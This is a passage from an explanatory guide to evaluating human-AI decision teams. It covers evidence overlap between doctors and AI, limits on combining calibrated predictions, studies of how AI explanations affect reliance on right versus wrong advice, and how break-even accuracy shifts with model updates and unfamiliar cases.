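| 2 | 73.4% | 87.1% |

With the strong AI, an explanation that raised her trust from 0.25 to 1 would increase the team's accuracy by more than four points. With the weak AI, the same explanation would lower accuracy by about one point, because her low trust had limited how much she double-counted the evidence she shared with the AI. A designer who measured low trust and tried to correct it could therefore make a team less accurate.

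An explanation might instead make her aware of the overlap. Prescience's breakdown could show an anaesthetist that most of a high risk estimate comes from the patient's body mass index, which she had already considered. If she then gave the AI's evidence the correct weight, about a seventh of what she gives her own, her accuracy with the weak AI would rise from 75.1% to 76.1%, the highest it can go. That is still less than a tenth of a percentage point above what she achieves alone. Experiments would need to test whether anaesthetists actually use a breakdown in this way.

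### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 643 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, assigned at random. The estimates come from 315 of the workers and 2,199 pairs of answers. For each pair, the worker answered alone, said how confident they were, talked to the AI and answered again.

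AI assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% Llama scored alone. Kong and colleagues sorted the two AIs into regions using these observed accuracies rather than the threshold formulas, so ChatBench illustrates the model more than it tests it.

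By one estimate, workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.32). The estimate uses the AI's success rate over up to 50 attempts at each question as the measure of its evidence. Workers saw only one conversation, not that rate, so some of their apparent distrust may be due to missing information.

Kong and colleagues simulated the effect of better-calibrated trust by applying a rule to the questions on which worker and AI disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. With GPT-4o, it picked the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below the accuracy of GPT-4o alone.

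With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers reading the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not use. If they are right, a written answer can contain evidence about its own correctness that a success rate leaves out, and the model's assumption that the format makes no difference is too strong. ChatBench can't settle this, because no comparison group saw Llama's answers without the reasoning.

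Both AI models date from 2024, and much stronger ones had replaced them by late 2026, so a hospital should not expect the same 21-point gain or the same trust from its own staff and a current AI. If overlap and trust stayed the same, the team model would predict that a more capable AI moves the team further into the region where the AI alone is more accurate than the team.

#### Measuring the overlap

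A hospital can estimate evidence overlap from the same unaided judgments it collects for the joint error table, if its doctors give probabilities as well as answers. For each case, it converts the doctor's and the AI's probabilities into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Then, using only cases with the same true outcome, it fits a line predicting the doctor's log-odds from the AI's. The slope of that line is λ in the model.

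Using this method, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the workers' estimated level of trust, an AI could have lowered their accuracy only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The worked example with an overlap of 0.9 is therefore very different from ChatBench. A doctor and an AI that read the same scan might have an overlap closer to 0.9.

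The estimates are rough. A second method, which infers overlap from how workers weighted the AI, gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing their order. One method puts workers' awareness of the overlap at about 0.3 and the other at 1, so workers didn't ignore the overlap completely, but we can't tell from the data how much they double-counted. The slope also reflects shared difficulty. If a doctor and an AI are both unsure about the same blurred scans, the slope will be positive even if they look at different features.

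Switching to a more capable AI may not reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work. If a better model draws more cues at random from the same pool of data, the doctor will already have the same share of them as before. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that real models do not follow this pattern exactly. Still, giving the AI information that the doctor lacks, such as data from a new sensor, is a more direct way to lower overlap.

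### No guarantee without knowledge of the pair

A confidence display might seem to solve the problem. If the doctor and the AI each state a calibrated probability, the team could average the two or follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe in general. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

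- The question has two possible answers, and the team's score is its plain accuracy.
- Each member gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes.
- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. It does not use chance, and nobody has adapted it to data on how the two members' predictions relate.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if the team never does worse than its less accurate member on any set of cases. This is a much lower standard than complementary performance. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same member, except possibly where the other is completely certain. Any other rule will make the team less accurate than both members on some set of cases.

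This small example uses the method from Peng and colleagues' proof. Suppose a doctor and an AI both estimate the chance that the answer is yes in each of 34 cases.

| Cases | True answer | Doctor's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

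The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor says 80% in 15 cases, and the answer is yes in 12 of them. She says 40% in five cases, and the answer is yes in two. When she says 100%, she is always right. The same holds for the AI. Working alone, each gets 5 of the 34 cases wrong.

If the team averages the two probabilities, it gets six cases wrong. In all six cases where the true answer is no, one member says 40% and the other says 80%, so the average is 60% and the team answers yes. Following the more confident member gives the same six errors, because 80% is further from an even chance than 40%. The AI's 80% is calibrated, since the true answer is yes in 12 of the 15 cases where it says 80%. But calibration alone can't show that the true answer is no in all three of those cases where the doctor says 40%.

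Someone who had seen these cases could write a better rule, which would get all 34 right by answering no whenever one member gives a probability of 40% and the other gives 80%. At another hospital, where the same pair of probabilities usually meant yes, the rule would mostly be wrong. So a hospital needs data on its own doctors and AI together, and a calibrated confidence display cannot guarantee an improvement.

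The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a team can still succeed, as in the colorectal study, where endoscopists working with the AI did better than either did alone. The theorem also depends on the scoring rule. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, which penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the outcome, averaging the two members' probabilities never does worse than the worse member. They leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

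#### Partial knowledge of the errors

A person may be able to guarantee that using an AI will improve her estimates without knowing exactly how her errors and the AI's are related. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who estimates a number and does not know how accurate the AI is. She can still be sure of improving on her own estimate if the AI's estimates track the truth by at least a known minimum amount and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation.

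Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are newer than the ChatBench models. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 survey experiments. Errors can be shared without shared evidence, since an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. But the correlation makes a guarantee harder to get, whatever its cause.

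They also tried to lower the correlation by changing the instructions, such as by asking the AI to consider what people might have missed. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative. It fell to −0.34 when the AI was told to reason as a contrarian on the survey predictions. The AI's own error rose by about a quarter, but the error of the combined prediction fell by about 4%. An AI can therefore become less accurate on its own and still slightly improve the combined prediction, but changing the instructions alone rarely achieved this.

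#### Correcting only obvious errors

One arrangement keeps its guarantee under the theorem. In it, one member decides each case unless the other is completely certain. If the doctor decides the 34 cases except where the AI says 100%, errors fall from 5 to 3, because the AI corrects the two cases where she said 40% and the answer was yes. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where officials leave a line call to a machine when it is certain.

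The roles can also be reversed. An AI could predict falls in blood oxygen, and the anaesthetist could overrule it only when she has conclusive evidence that it is wrong, such as seeing that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. An explanation would help if it led her to notice such evidence, by showing that the AI's warning is based on the sensor's reading.

The guarantee requires certainty. Calibrated 95% confidence is not enough, because the AI may be wrong far more than 5% of the time when the doctor disagrees with it. Testing can't establish certainty either, since an AI that has overruled doctors 300 times without a mistake could still be wrong in up to about 1% of such cases.

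## Find out what the explanation does to right and wrong advice

The joint error table and the estimate of evidence overlap describe a doctor and an AI before anyone adds an explanation. To learn what the explanation does, a tester has to show people recommendations with and without it, then score their decisions separately for right and wrong advice. The overall score is not enough, because it can rise when people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

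### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues set out to match the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot runs, unaided people had scored 87%, 85% and 67% on these tasks, so they picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was right 65% of the time.

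On the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. They learned after every decision whether they had been right.

About 100 people did each task unaided, and about 100 used each version of the display. Every version showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence:

- *Confidence only* added nothing else.
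- *Top-one explanations* highlighted the words that most favoured the recommended answer.
- *Top-two explanations* also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that favoured the other answer.
- *Adaptive explanations* showed the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median (about 89% on the reviews), and only the top-one highlights otherwise.

LIME, a widely used program, chose the highlighted words by estimating how much each one influenced the model's output. In another version of the adaptive display, one of the researchers picked the phrases by hand. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher prepared those too. The researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations to at most two sentences for correct answers, and wrote equally concise supporting arguments in the same tone for wrong ones.

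On beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. Teams scored 89% with the confidence display and 88% with top-one explanations. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The spread of individual scores implies, with 95% confidence, that the explanations' effect was between lowering accuracy by 2.4 points and raising it by 0.6, so even a one-point gain on this task is unlikely. The differences on book reviews and LSAT questions were not significant either (p = 0.22 and 0.64), and neither top-two nor adaptive explanations did significantly better. Every team, with or without explanations, beat both the AI alone and people alone.

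The confidence display was hard to beat because the AI's confidence helped identify its mistakes. The AI got eight beer reviews wrong, and seven of them were among the 25 on which it was less confident. Suppose a participant accepted its answers on the 25 more confident reviews and judged the rest alone, at the average unaided accuracy of 82%. She would get 24 right in the first group and 20.5 in the second, or 89% overall, the same as the confidence group's score. The match is partly luck, since people probably also find the uncertain reviews harder. But it shows how much a simple rule could raise accuracy without any explanation. Later researchers reanalysed the data against an ideal decision-maker to measure how much better people could have done.

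### What the overall score concealed

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-one explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. With 42 right recommendations and eight wrong ones, a one-point gain on right advice offsets a loss of about five points on wrong advice. If the AI had been less accurate, the explanations would have lowered participants' overall accuracy. The break-even accuracy is the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses are equal.

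Top-two explanations had weaker effects in both directions, probably because the evidence for the other answer made people consider it. The adaptive version, meant to combine the strengths of both, made participants agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but this did not raise accuracy. Even on the 25 less confident beer reviews, the AI was right 18 times. A participant who rejects ten of those recommendations at random loses about seven right answers and corrects about three wrong ones. To raise accuracy, an explanation has to help people doubt the wrong recommendations in particular.

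Better-written explanations did not solve this. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-picked adaptive explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones, but participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

#### Why book reviews were different

On book reviews, top-one explanations raised accuracy by 5 points over the confidence display when the AI was wrong. The AI made only eight wrong recommendations, so this added less than one point to the overall score. In the other two tasks, the explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

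Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. But they also write that the AI's errors were more strongly correlated with people's errors on book reviews than on the other tasks, which seems to contradict their explanation.

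Both can be true if, for example, unaided people get 60% right on the eight reviews the AI gets wrong and 90% right on the other 42. Most people would then spot each of the AI's mistakes, but people would still be four times as likely to err on those eight reviews as on the rest. Their overall accuracy would be 85%, as in the pilot.

Obvious mistakes still can't fully explain the result, because participants who saw the AI's confidence without an explanation were shown the same mistakes. The highlights may have made a bad answer look worse, for example by showing only a few weak phrases in support of a positive verdict, but nobody tested this.

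### Newer models on puzzles and logic questions

Language models can now write the kind of explanation that Bansal and colleagues had to prepare by hand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with other displays in two studies separate from its three-step experiment with 27 people. One study used visual puzzles, in which participants picked the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, and the other used LSAT questions with four options. Each participant answered ten items, and the AI was right on six. With 20 people in each group, every display was tested on 120 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

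| Task and display | Right advice accepted (of 120) | Wrong advice corrected (of 80) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 101 (84.2%) | 13 (16.2%) | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 91 (75.8%) | 30 (37.5%) | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 75 (62.5%) | 22 (27.5%) | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 107 (89.2%) | 38 (47.5%) | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 82 (68.3%) | 29 (36.2%) | 55.5% |
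| LSAT, probabilities | 66 (55.0%) | 28 (35.0%) | 47.0% |

#### Visual puzzles

People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI display, depending on the display. The differences among displays were not significant. Participants given written explanations accepted more right advice and recovered from fewer errors than those given probabilities. Persuasion would produce this pattern, but neither difference is firmly established. Tests across all four AI displays gave p = 0.210 for accepting right advice and p = 0.055 for error recovery.

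The displays also used different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, supplied the answers and written explanations for one group, and DCNet, a separate network, supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each display so that both AIs had the same accuracy. The puzzles that DCNet got wrong may therefore have been easier for people than those Claude got wrong.

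If the difference in error recovery is real, the probabilities may have helped because they covered all eight options. A participant who doubted the AI's first choice could consider the option it ranked second.

A simple rule applied to the same probabilities would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the participants. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is more than ten points above that of the next option, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. All of the gain came from accepting more of the right advice (95%), since the rule's error recovery was slightly lower than the participants', at 31.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only ten puzzles.

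#### Logic questions

On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations improved participants' decisions on both right and wrong advice. Participants who saw them made 48 more correct decisions out of 200 than those who saw only the answer, 32 on right advice and 16 on wrong advice. If the explanations had only made the advice more persuasive, participants would have done worse when it was wrong. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

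The gain in accuracy over every other display was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less clear, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one may be a copying mistake. No group worked unaided, so the study can't show that 72.5% is better than people would have done alone.

The expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, had modest results. Their writers had argued for wrong answers in as polished a way as for right ones, so participants could tell little from the quality of an argument about whether the answer was correct. ChatGPT-5 was instead instructed to explain how each of the four options related to the question. A participant who can read what is wrong with the alternatives, or notice that the case against one of them is weak, has more information than one who reads a single defence.

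The probabilities were of little use on this task, probably because the model often assigned a very high probability to its chosen answer whether or not it was right, according to an earlier version of the paper.

#### How the claims changed

That earlier version presented the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI but no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate. It treated the low error recovery on the puzzles as evidence. It also offered a psychological account, in which people must translate a written explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes but can use a written explanation of an argument as it is.

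The current version describes the puzzle differences as non-significant and treats the automatic rule as a benchmark rather than a tested condition. Its main conclusion, that the best form of support depends on the task, is easier to defend but still goes slightly beyond what the design can show. The two studies used different tasks, but also different models to write the explanations and different instructions for writing them, so any of these could have caused the different results.

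### Do explanations persuade whatever their truth?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it.

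Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the displays (p = 0.44), although they had predicted before collecting data that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Participants relied on the AI most when its explanations were neutral, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone, and relied on it less as the language became extreme. They also took much longer to decide after reading the most extreme versions.

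So a plain paragraph of reasons was enough to make people agree, and more forceful rhetoric seems to have put them off. When Marusich and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions, they found that explanations had increased reliance on the wrong ones at least as much as on the right ones. This analysis was exploratory, but it matches the pattern on beer reviews. It also helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. If an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting 3% more of its right predictions and 7% more of its wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged.

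GPT-4o wrote these explanations from facts that participants could already see in the table, and nobody can confirm from a student's study hours and absences that the student will pass. The result therefore supports the persuasion account, but it fits equally well with the view that explanations fail when they add no information or can't be checked.

#### Readers who cannot solve the problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, so they had to depend on the explanation. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and 25 people saw each display.

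| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only persuaded people would raise both acceptance rates equally and leave the difference at about six points. The one-sided argument comes closest to this. It is the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers more.

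In the paper, participants who read a full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, without accepting more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the two-sided display. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided display improves people's judgment, but its figures do not support this for traces.

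People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided display, which matters if wrong answers are especially harmful. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so gaps of up to 14 points between two displays could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues' top-two explanations, the nearest equivalent, also reduced over-reliance but lost some of the benefit when the advice was right.

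### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a team only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Their main example is a maze. The AI reports that a path to the exit exists, and the person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall.

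Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The AI proposes an answer and the person checks it, so even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell when it is. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she accepts the AI's answer in 10% of cases and solves the other 90% herself, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

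Whether an explanation lets a person check the AI's answer depends on the question as well as the format. A person can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. If the AI highlights praise in a film review to show that the review is positive, the person still has to read the rest, even if those words did influence the model, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

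Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlights and similar explanations rarely expose errors. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as in the film review, so nothing looks wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices may reject a correct answer. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. In the maze, a path drawn afterwards by a different program would work just as well.

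An explanation may also let a person check only part of the AI's answer. If the AI draws a path that runs through a wall, the person knows that this path fails, but another may exist. When the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three would help, because the person could then compare them. ChatGPT-5's comments on all four LSAT options are a looser version of the same idea.

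#### The evidence for checking

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did in five results, and the team reached complementary performance in all of them. In the other 24, the team reached complementary performance only three times, including two results from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three it did equally well with no explanation.

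The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it as falling short of complementary performance because the AI outperformed top human players. The theory also needs a way to identify checkable explanations in advance. Fok and Weld classed the expert LSAT explanations as uncheckable, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question raised accuracy by 24 points. If the theory is right, the difference must lie in the explanations, so a tester can't tell from the task alone whether an explanation is checkable.

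*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Participants checked AI-generated answers against a document, using either the full text, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether it supported the answer. Those with the passages worked faster than those with the full text and reached comparable quality. Those with the explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long. Readers who rely on an explanation are trusting a second AI judgment instead of seeing the evidence themselves, as they can with a passage.

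*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but verifiable sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

The exception is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 736 case responses by physicians. When the AI's advice included a supporting citation, physicians who were wrong at first switched to a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who were right at first resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the physicians appear to have treated a citation as a sign of quality. A source helps people check an answer only if they read it, which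 is easier when the relevant passage is already on the screen.

#### Questions that nobody can check

For many tasks where institutions want explanations, nobody can check the answer when the decision is made. An anaesthetist cannot check whether a patient's oxygen will fall in the next five minutes, and a judge cannot check whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld point out that this also affects how to interpret results that are split by whether the advice was right or wrong. Two loan applicants with identical records can get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. The usual measure counts a loan officer who follows the advice both times as over-relying once, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

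One proposal is to judge people by whether they followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what they could know. That standard is fairer to the person, but for someone choosing between two displays, the plain counts are still the place to start because they show how many decisions people got right with each display. If the outcome depends partly on chance, some over-reliance will remain under any display.

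### Does the explanation add information?

Checking works because the explanation gives the reader something she did not have, such as a path or a passage. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of whether a written justification does this. Raters judge whether an AI's answer is right, first without the justification and then with it. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the first judgment was right. They calculate the share of correct second judgments in each group and average the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

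In a small study of competition-style maths problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI raters that were not allowed to reason before judging improved from 55.0% without justifications to 84.8% with them. When allowed to work through the problem first, they improved only from 85.0% to 90.8%. Justifications helped most when they supplied working that the rater had not done. Similarly, a doctor will learn little from an explanation that lists evidence she has already considered.

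The remaining results come from AI raters, so they are weaker evidence about people. Across seven models, more accurate ones tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on human preferences had a similar effect in one small model. Before the training, the rater caught 71.7% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had fooled it at first, once it read the justifications. After the training, it caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made bad justifications more fluent. These results support the persuasion account, and they mean testers shouldn't assume that a more accurate model will also give more useful explanations.

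Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Simpler language, numbered steps and a more professional style had no consistent benefit, and on the arithmetic problems all three made things worse. Adding information worked better:

- *For maths*, a model compared each justification with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08.
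- *For factual questions*, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the ones it had flagged. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

The second method is close to asking another AI for its opinion. A hospital with a checker that good should also test whether it would get better results by showing doctors the checker's answer or by using the stronger model from the start. The first method needs only several attempts by the same model, and it adds a warning tied to a particular step.

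## Calculate whether the effect survives new cases and model updates

A test measures an explanation's effect at a single level of AI accuracy. After release, the AI may make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases, or its developer may replace it with a better model. If an explanation helps people when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong, either change can reverse the explanation's overall effect. The test results are enough to estimate the AI accuracy at which the effect would reverse.

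### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right recommendations on which the person decides correctly, and w the error recovery. Then:

team accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Suppose an explanation raises r by g and lowers w by l. Team accuracy changes by p × g − (1 − p) × l, which is a gain only if:

p > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It is 50% if the loss on wrong advice equals the gain on right advice, and 75% if the loss is three times the gain.

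Explanation A from the anaesthetist example has that ratio, because it raises her accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 when the AI is wrong. It added a point to team accuracy with an AI that was right 80% of the time, but would subtract a point if the AI were right only 70% of the time. Explanation B improves her decisions both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, so it helps however often the AI is right.

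The formula can also compare two displays. In the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, people who saw written explanations scored 8.3 points higher than people who saw probabilities when the AI's advice was right, and 21.2 points lower when it was wrong. The two displays therefore break even when the AI is right about 72% of the time, and written explanations give better results above that level. The table applies the measured rates to other levels of AI accuracy.

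| AI accuracy | Team with written explanations | Team with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (as tested) | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| 90% | 77.4% | 72.0% |

Written explanations overtake probabilities as the AI improves, but in the last two rows both teams do much worse than the AI would alone.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than people who saw probabilities, by 34.2 points when the advice was right and 12.5 points when it was wrong. Their overall lead would therefore be between 12.5 and 34.2 points at any AI accuracy.

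#### How uncertain the 72% is

Even if every decision on the puzzles were independent, the 95% interval would be about −2 to 18 points for the gain on right advice and 8 to 35 points for the loss on wrong advice. The interval for the break-even accuracy starts at about 42% and has no upper limit below 100%, so written explanations might never lead to better decisions than probabilities, however accurate the AI is.

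The true uncertainty is even greater, because each person made ten of the decisions and the two displays used different AI models and puzzles. Estimating the break-even accuracy to within five percentage points would require about 30 times as much data, or about 600 people per display. With a sample of ordinary size, a tester can use the formula to see whether a change in AI accuracy would raise or lower the result, but not to set a precise cut-off.

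### When some errors cost more than others

If accepting a wrong recommendation costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, the loss on wrong advice counts k times, and the condition becomes:

p > k × l / (g + k × l)

With k at 4, the break-even accuracy on the puzzles rises from 72% to 91%.

In medicine, the harm from each kind of mistake usually depends on what the AI recommended. The hospital in the earlier example considers one missed drop in blood oxygen as bad as ten false alarms. When the AI gives an all-clear, accepting wrong advice means a missed drop and rejecting right advice means a false alarm, so k is 10. When the AI raises an alarm, these outcomes are swapped, so k is 0.1.

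If explanation A has the same effects on both kinds of advice, its break-even accuracy is 97% for all-clears and 23% for alarms. Accuracy here means the share of all-clears or of alarms that are right, and the two shares may be very different. A hospital might find that the explanation is worth showing with alarms but not with all-clears. It would first have to measure the gain and the loss separately for each, since a doctor may respond differently to a reassuring explanation and a worrying one.

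### Whether the two rates stay fixed

All these calculations vary the AI's accuracy but hold r and w at their measured values. This is reasonable if the AI makes more or fewer mistakes of the same kinds. But a better model may stop making the obvious mistakes and keep making the subtle ones, which people catch less often. If error recovery on the puzzles fell by half with each display, the loss on wrong advice would also halve, and the break-even accuracy would drop from 72% to 56%.

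People may also rely on the AI more or less depending on what they learn about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants learned that a language model had argued for a false answer four times in a row. The model still changed their minds 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer, and 21% of the time when they had been very confident. Among participants who received no feedback, the figures were 89% and 44%. If users don't notice that an AI has become less accurate, they may therefore rely on it almost as much as before, which would hurt the team even though the formula would still apply.

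Practice can also change how often people accept the AI's answers, even when the AI stays the same. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used confidence scores to judge whether an AI's answers were right. When the scores were too high, participants at first accepted 62% of the wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. A short test would have measured only the early rates.

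### Unfamiliar cases

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into cases for training the AI and cases for testing it. The test cases then resemble the training cases, so the AI performs about as well as it ever will. Once the AI is in use, the cases may differ from those it was built or tested on (distribution shift). For example, a hospital might start treating younger patients than those in its old records.

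In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people can make up for the AI's weakness on unfamiliar cases. They used three tasks and left one group of cases out of the AI's training in each:

- *Pretrial release:* predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release. The AI learned only from defendants aged 25 or over.
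- *Reoffending:* predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI learned only from those aged 26 or over.
- *Professions:* choosing one of five professions from a short online biography. The AI learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters.

Each task had 1,296 crowd workers, divided among six versions of the display. Each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of unaided people and of the AI on the same cases.

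| Task | Person, familiar | AI, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's accuracy fell by between 7 and 13 points on unfamiliar cases. A ten-point fall would turn explanation A's small gain into a small loss. These falls are not typical, because Liu and colleagues looked for splits that would lower accuracy as much as possible.

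The teams did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks, but the gap shrank on unfamiliar cases. There, some teams scored slightly above the AI in the two tasks about defendants, though never by a significant margin, and teams in the professions task still did clearly worse than the AI. A weaker AI, about as accurate as the people using it, did not produce complementary performance here, although it had in the 2021 experiment with beer reviews.

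#### Both rates moved

These results also show that the rates of agreement with right and wrong predictions can change along with the AI's accuracy. In the pretrial task, participants agreed less often with the AI's wrong predictions when the defendants were unfamiliar, and in most versions of the display they also agreed less often with its right ones. In the professions task, they agreed more often with right predictions on unfamiliar cases in most versions, and about as often with wrong ones.

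A change in trust can't be the whole reason, because people who never saw the AI's predictions in the pretrial task also agreed less with the wrong ones. For them, agreement only means that they happened to give the same answer, so the AI's mistakes on young defendants must have been less like people's own mistakes. A hospital that expects new kinds of patients should therefore make a new joint error table for them, as well as a new estimate of the AI's accuracy.

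#### Explanations that users can explore

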